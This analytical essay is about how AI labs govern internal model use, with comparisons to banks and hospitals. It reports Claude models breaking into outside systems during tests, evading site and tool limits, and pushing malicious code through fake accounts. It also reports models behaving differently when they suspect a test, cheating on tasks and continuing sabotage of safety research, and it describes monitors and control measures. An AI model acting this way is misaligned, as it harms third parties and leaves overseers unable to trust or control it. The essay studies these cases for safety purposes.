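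Employees have more ways to object than JPMorgan's risk managers had. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and the chief executive sees internal criticism of the draft before approving it. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and they have more than one recipient to choose from. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unfounded ones.

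But a bad decision may not breach the policy. If the chief executive follows every step and deploys a model that an engineer considers dangerous, the engineer has no breach to report and can only use the feedback process. An outside firm will check about once a year whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments, but Anthropic says the check won't cover whether the results were good. Procedural checks do turn up real problems. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The second lapse is more worrying, because a weak test can put a model in too low a tier.

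### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic has to get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means that two years of normal progress happen in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Doubled progress would then be an improvement of about 81 times (9 × 9) in a single year.

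In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Suppose progress would have dropped to a threefold gain a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Two years at the slower rate would also give a ninefold gain, so AI is doubling the pace. The threshold still wouldn't be met, because overall progress has only held steady.

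Anthropic reasons that the threshold should identify the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend may well continue. That is sensible for forecasting but less sensible as the trigger for an outside review of internal use, because the opportunity for sabotage depends on how much of the lab's work its models do, and in this example they would be doing a lot. The judgment was already getting harder before the change. In February, while deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, Anthropic wrote that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

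Anthropic's policy also no longer contains a firm promise to stop. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model, it is clear that no competitor is close to having one, and it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

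Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. This could be true of public releases and of research in general. But the change means that reviewers inside the company can't point to a result agreed in advance that requires a pause regardless of what rivals do. They have to win the argument for a pause when researchers already want the model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision with the same two executives.

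### What happened in Anthropic's tests and internal use

Anthropic has published several accounts of its models doing things inside the company that nobody intended. The most serious are in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that limit hacking by the public versions.

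The same outside partner had built all four tests. A committee that assessed only the model's capabilities and behavior could have missed the problem, because the fault was in the model's connection to the network.

Anthropic's first search for such break-ins also missed one. It covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, and found three cases, which the company disclosed on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts that METR, an outside group, had asked to see, staff found a set the search had overlooked. It contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic learned of this case about seven months after it happened, and only because of METR's request.

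The company then searched 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That's reassuring, but four known cases are a limited test, because a method that caught only 80% of incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The reviewer was also a version of the model under investigation.

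A month later came Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), with milder cases of four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

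Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic informed each agency and the White House. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact. The cases matter for approval gates because a condition on an approval offers no protection if the agent can get around it.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a stronger remedy than giving the model another instruction, because a model can't submit a form on a site it can't reach. But tests without the live web are less like the conditions in which customers use Claude, so they may reveal less about how it behaves there.

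Other failures involved people and software that the safeguards didn't cover. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters to stop them from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on contractors' chats, which totaled 133 million. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to another disclosure in the August report, an instance of agents having access to sensitive resources with no monitoring or restrictions. Neither disclosure means that someone did harm. In the first case, a review of Anthropic's decision alone would have found nothing wrong, because the company had chosen the right safeguard but did not apply it to one large group of users for eleven months.

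### When OpenAI paused its own work

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes in some detail how the company restricted its own use of new models. It was published on August 18, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be the first with hacking abilities at the Critical level. The framework calls for safeguards before such a model is released.

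Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case. Some work resumed under new controls, but a significant number of projects were still on hold in mid-August. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff did smaller runs to see how the model behaved.

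On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, and it began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Before that, it monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as internal coding agents, but not every run with tools. In the new system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

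Under that rule, work stops by default if a doubt is unresolved. At the launch of GPT-4o's flattering update, by contrast, testers with a vague doubt had to persuade others to wait. The pause can still be slow to take effect. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of noticing a problem, so a pause could come an hour later, and an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. Over the summer, Anthropic introduced a faster control for one kind of danger. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

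OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a lab will restrict its own work even when doing so is expensive and delays research. The company says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and it estimates that monitoring uses additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a researcher who studies AI risk, says that Anthropic also slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety.

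The pauses are weaker evidence that a review can prevent trouble, because the first one followed an incident. OpenAI also decided itself when each project was safe to resume. It describes restrictions on training, testing and other research workloads, but doesn't mention taking any model away from employees who were using it for everyday work.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month-long pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participation was voluntary, and these are only four of the twelve companies with published policies.

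Anthropic's August risk report then got two separate reviews. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low." Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also gave "low" as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

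Agreement that a model is safe because it can't do much doesn't extend to more capable models. Each of those needs a new argument, and the reviewers were saying that Anthropic didn't yet have a convincing one. The risk report covered Anthropic's models up to July 15, and the review came out more than three months later, on October 20. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

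METR had much better access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research. It again agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The disagreement was therefore about which tier the models belonged in, a question that a company might settle in its own favor if it decided alone.

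Readers can't easily judge who was right. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible because the evidence concerned how AI speeds up research at a leading lab. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. Even the researchers at both organizations who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

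Cotra thinks people are more enthusiastic about outside auditors than the science justifies. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way of checking it, and she argues that the study of whether AI could escape human control has neither. For example, a lab can report good scores on alignment tests when training has merely taught the model to do well on those tests. Outside review can still be useful. Anthropic found its fourth incident because METR was going to see the transcripts, and recognizing a break-in didn't require settled science. But while an auditor can confirm that a review took place and that the safeguards were switched on, they can't yet certify that a powerful model is safe to use.

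### What the law requires

GovAI describes the labs' voluntary policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state summaries of these risk assessments, which gives officials some information about models the public has never seen. A lab doesn't need the state's permission before its staff start using a model, so the law doesn't create an approval gate.

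The EU's act is harder to apply because it exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A lab can argue that the exemption covers everything it does with an unreleased model. A regulator could answer that an agent writing a company's working code every day has gone well beyond testing. Anthropic's four break-ins complicate both arguments, because they happened during evaluations, which are as close to pure testing as internal use gets, but the systems Claude entered belonged to other people.

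## Which lessons from banks, hospitals and companies carry over to labs

California's law leaves labs free to design their own gates for internal use, and several researchers have urged them to copy older industries. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) took a common way of dividing responsibility for risk in banking and adapted it for AI companies. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) focused mainly on the rules for dangerous germs and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides. They chose these because harm from them, like harm from AI, can spread quickly and be hard to reverse.

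Some of the older rules from banks, hospitals and companies should work much the same way in labs, but others depend on things labs don't have, such as a long record of past failures.

### Rules that labs could adopt

The rule that a team shouldn't set its own risk tier carries over fairly easily. Loan officers altered figures to get past a cut-off, and researchers who want a new model for their work have a similar reason to describe it as a small step up from the last one. The main objection is that the people who best understand a lab's new model are often those who trained it, whereas a hospital's data scientist can screen a tool that somebody else built. Banks have a similar problem. Critics cited by Schuett say that risk staff often lack the skills to challenge the people taking the risks. A lab could ask researchers from other projects to set the tier, although they may want the model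 as well.

Changing who decides helps less if nobody can measure what separates the tiers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes." He thinks most of them turn out well, but he disputes the decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Whether the company decides alone matters a great deal when a decision is that close.

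Reviewers also need the standing to force changes, which bank regulators consider part of "effective challenge". Banks try to give reviewers this standing by separating three jobs. Product teams manage the risks of what they build. Risk and compliance staff help those teams and challenge them. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check whether the arrangement works and report to the board of directors.

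Labs have most often been urged to add internal auditors. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that auditors could find risk procedures that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and take reports from whistleblowers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare what these auditors might examine. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and delays releases, and its findings go out of date quickly as models and attacks change. Auditing governance, such as the rules on who may override a gate, costs less, and the findings stay valid longer.

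For internal deployment, governance looks like the better place to start. An auditor could list every model that staff used in the past six months and check whether each had a recorded decision before its first use. This check might have found Microsoft's Bing test in India. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists, partly because the lab can then control who sees its secrets.

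There is little evidence that any of this reduces risk. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of the banks' model in 2022 and found none. One survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions may not reflect a real reduction. Schuett favors the comparison with other industries, yet he doubts that even good evidence from them would settle the matter for AI companies, which concentrate on research and whose technology has such broad uses. In the 2023 article, he adds that auditors slow work down, may come under senior management's influence, and depend on individuals' ability to recognize bad practice. He still calls internal audit an "obvious first step."

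The case for giving reviewers standing within the company doesn't depend on those studies. Safety researchers who report to a lab's head of research would be in much the same position as JPMorgan's risk managers, who worked inside the trading unit. An auditor could tell the board that an executive had overruled the safety researchers, but the board would still have to act, and when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, he was back within days.

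Sampling low-tier cases should be easier in a lab than in a hospital, since the lab's own servers can log what its models do. But the worst cases may be extremely rare. If one session in 100,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including one. A sample that size could show whether teams often put projects in the wrong tier, but finding rare disasters requires checking nearly every session, which means using AI to read the logs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

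An approval should lapse when the use or the access changes, which is easier for labs to enforce than for hospitals. A hospital has to rely on somebody noticing that staff are using a tool for a new purpose, while a lab can set an agent's permissions to expire unless somebody renews them. But an unfinished model may change every day, and if each new version canceled the approval, staff would soon be renewing it without reading anything. A new kind of access or a clear jump in ability would be a more practical trigger than a new version.

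Labs should also record every outcome, including requests that teams withdraw. This takes little effort, and each record is more useful when there are few decisions to learn from. People may write less candidly if a court could read the file, and the records may contain trade secrets. Stix and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which labs write up a model's abilities and safeguards before using it internally and share the document with selected readers, such as cleared staff and government agencies. Outside readers matter because a fault in an internal model produces no public complaints. By contrast, ChatGPT's users quickly noticed that the GPT-4o update flattered them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that public scrutiny often leads companies to improve released systems, while their internal choices face no such pressure.

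### Where the comparison is weaker

Even with perfect records, a lab would need years to learn how often its biggest decisions go wrong. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of about 110 days between major releases. At that rate, ten release decisions take about three years. If none of the ten led to serious harm, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. A gate with that failure rate would have no failures in ten decisions about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

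Some bank loans default so rarely that banks have little data for estimating losses, and for some of those loans the Basel III rules no longer accept the banks' own estimates. A lab could likewise set a fixed limit that applies regardless of a model's test results, such as a ban on agents editing the system that monitors them. Agents may request access hundreds of times a week, so the lab could also use these smaller decisions to measure how often its reviewers miss ordinary faults. Reviewers who catch those faults might still miss a catastrophic one.

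Labs also have no past cases of the worst harms to test against. A hospital can check a sepsis detector on the records of patients who had sepsis, but a lab has no such records of powerful models secretly sabotaging their successors. It can simulate sabotage, but a test that catches the simulated kind may miss the real kind.

Industries that handle dangerous materials offer some guidance because they restrict access before a disaster happens. Stix and colleagues repeatedly found limits on who inside an organization may use a material. They recommend that labs give staff different levels of access to advanced models according to need, and possibly require security clearance. They also propose a board to supervise internal deployment decisions and a team to enforce the rules daily. The analogy is limited because a model, unlike a pesticide, could use an employee's password, so labs also have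 to restrict what the model can access.

Access levels would also reduce the number of reviews. A hospital can review a sepsis detector as a single use, but a lab's employees may ask one general model to do almost anything. Suppose 2,000 employees each have ten regular uses for it. Spending an hour on each of those 20,000 uses would take about ten reviewers a full year, and by then the lab would have a newer model. Reviewers could instead approve a few kinds of access, such as reading documents or running code on an isolated machine, and review individual uses only when they need more access. This approach could miss some risky uses. An agent that drafts a report on which safety tests to drop needs no special access, yet its advice could do more damage than a bad line of code.

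Competition affects every industry in the comparison, but it may put more pressure on labs. If a hospital delays an AI scribe by a month, it loses a month of benefit. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in AI, in which the lab that first automates its own research can use that lead to get further ahead. A month's delay could then set a lab back by much more than a month. This makes a slow review harder to defend inside a lab, but it also makes a bad approval more harmful, because the same automation would spread a faulty model's work through everything the lab builds next. Labs could save time by starting the review while the model is still in training, if they repeat the important tests on the finished version.

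### When a model suspects a test

Advanced AI models often suspect that they are being tested, which a bank's loan-default model can't do. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

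The 96% measures how often a model suspects a test. A model that suspected a test every time would score 100% even if the suspicion never changed what it did. To find out whether suspicion changes behavior, researchers have to compare what a model does when it suspects a test with what it does when it doesn't.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents at OpenAI respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in real use. All six models they studied behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use, so a gate that relied on those tests would have been too strict, if anything. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test did, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose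 was right or wrong.

A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that was easy to cheat on, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is directly relevant to the model that AISI tested. It comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and the writer calls it very tentative. If the gap were that large in real reviews, a committee that saw a 7% cheating rate would be underestimating the problem almost fivefold.

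In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic reported little or nothing about whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation and found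 that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

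More realistic tests are a partial remedy. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* describes a test environment that AISI built to imitate a commercial coding tool. Models did little better than chance at telling its records from those of real use. But the task itself can still reveal that it is a test, because agents rarely find such convenient opportunities for sabotage in ordinary work.

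### One request, three reviews

Suppose a lab's engineers want to give a new coding agent write access to the code that controls how the lab trains its next model. The agent can already read the code and suggest changes, but the engineers are tired of copying them in by hand.

A bank-style validator would ask how good the agent's changes are and how much depends on them. The validator could have the agent redo 1,000 old tasks whose results the lab already knows, then compare its mistakes with the engineers'. They would also check that the agent hadn't seen the answers in training. If the agent causes four serious bugs and the engineers caused six, the agent passes, and the validator sets an error rate at which the agent would lose its access.

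This measures ordinary mistakes on routine work. If only two of the 1,000 tasks involved the code that runs safety tests on the next model, the validator would learn almost nothing about how the agent behaves when working on that code. The agent might also be more careful than usual if it recognized the old tasks as a test.

A hospital-style committee would first ask who checks the agent's changes and whether they have time. If the agent submits 300 changes a day and four engineers can each review 25 properly, the other 200 will get a glance or wait in a queue. The validator's test would not have revealed this shortfall. The committee might let the agent edit an unused copy of the code, then run a pilot on one small project.

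A committee used to reviewing hospital tools would probably trust human checks too much at a lab. In the FAIR-AI process, a tool can stay out of the highest tier if a person reviews every output. That makes sense when a doctor can see that a note is wrong. But if an AI agent makes a harmful change to training code, the change may look fine even to an expert, and its effects may appear months later in a different model. Because the committee is used to asking about harm to patients, it might also look for harm to the engineers who use the agent and overlook the people who will use the next model.

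On a corporate routing form, applicants would state facts such as what the agent can read and change, whether it acts without confirmation, and whether it can reach the internet. Software could then assign the requirements within minutes. If the form covers write access, the company learns the most important fact in the request before either of the other reviews begins.

But a form only covers the risks its designers thought of. Microsoft's conditions for a sensitive use all concern effects on people. Since the agent only edits code, an engineer could honestly answer "no" to each one, and the request might never reach a full review. The form also wouldn't show that the lab keeps its safety tests in the same folder as its training code, so an agent allowed to edit the training code could also edit the tests.

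Banks, hospitals and companies would not normally check whether an AI agent might sabotage work on purpose. AISI has built tests for this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and watched for attempts to undermine safety research. A later version gives the model a half-finished job in which sabotage has already begun, and graders record whether the model corrects it, ignores it or makes it worse. AISI found that the newer models Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not start any sabotage unprompted, but Mythos Preview continued existing sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected the test.

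With results like these, the reviewers could reasonably grant the access with conditions that don't depend on the agent's good intentions. The lab would move the safety tests, the monitoring system and the agent's permissions to a place the agent can't edit. It would cap the agent at 100 changes a day, the most its engineers can properly review, and end the approval whenever a new model replaces the tested one. Random spot checks would be a poor substitute for the cap, because if engineers reviewed only 5% of the changes, a single sabotaged change would have a 95% chance of escaping review. The lab could then mix a few deliberately faulty changes in with the agent's and count how many the engineers stop.
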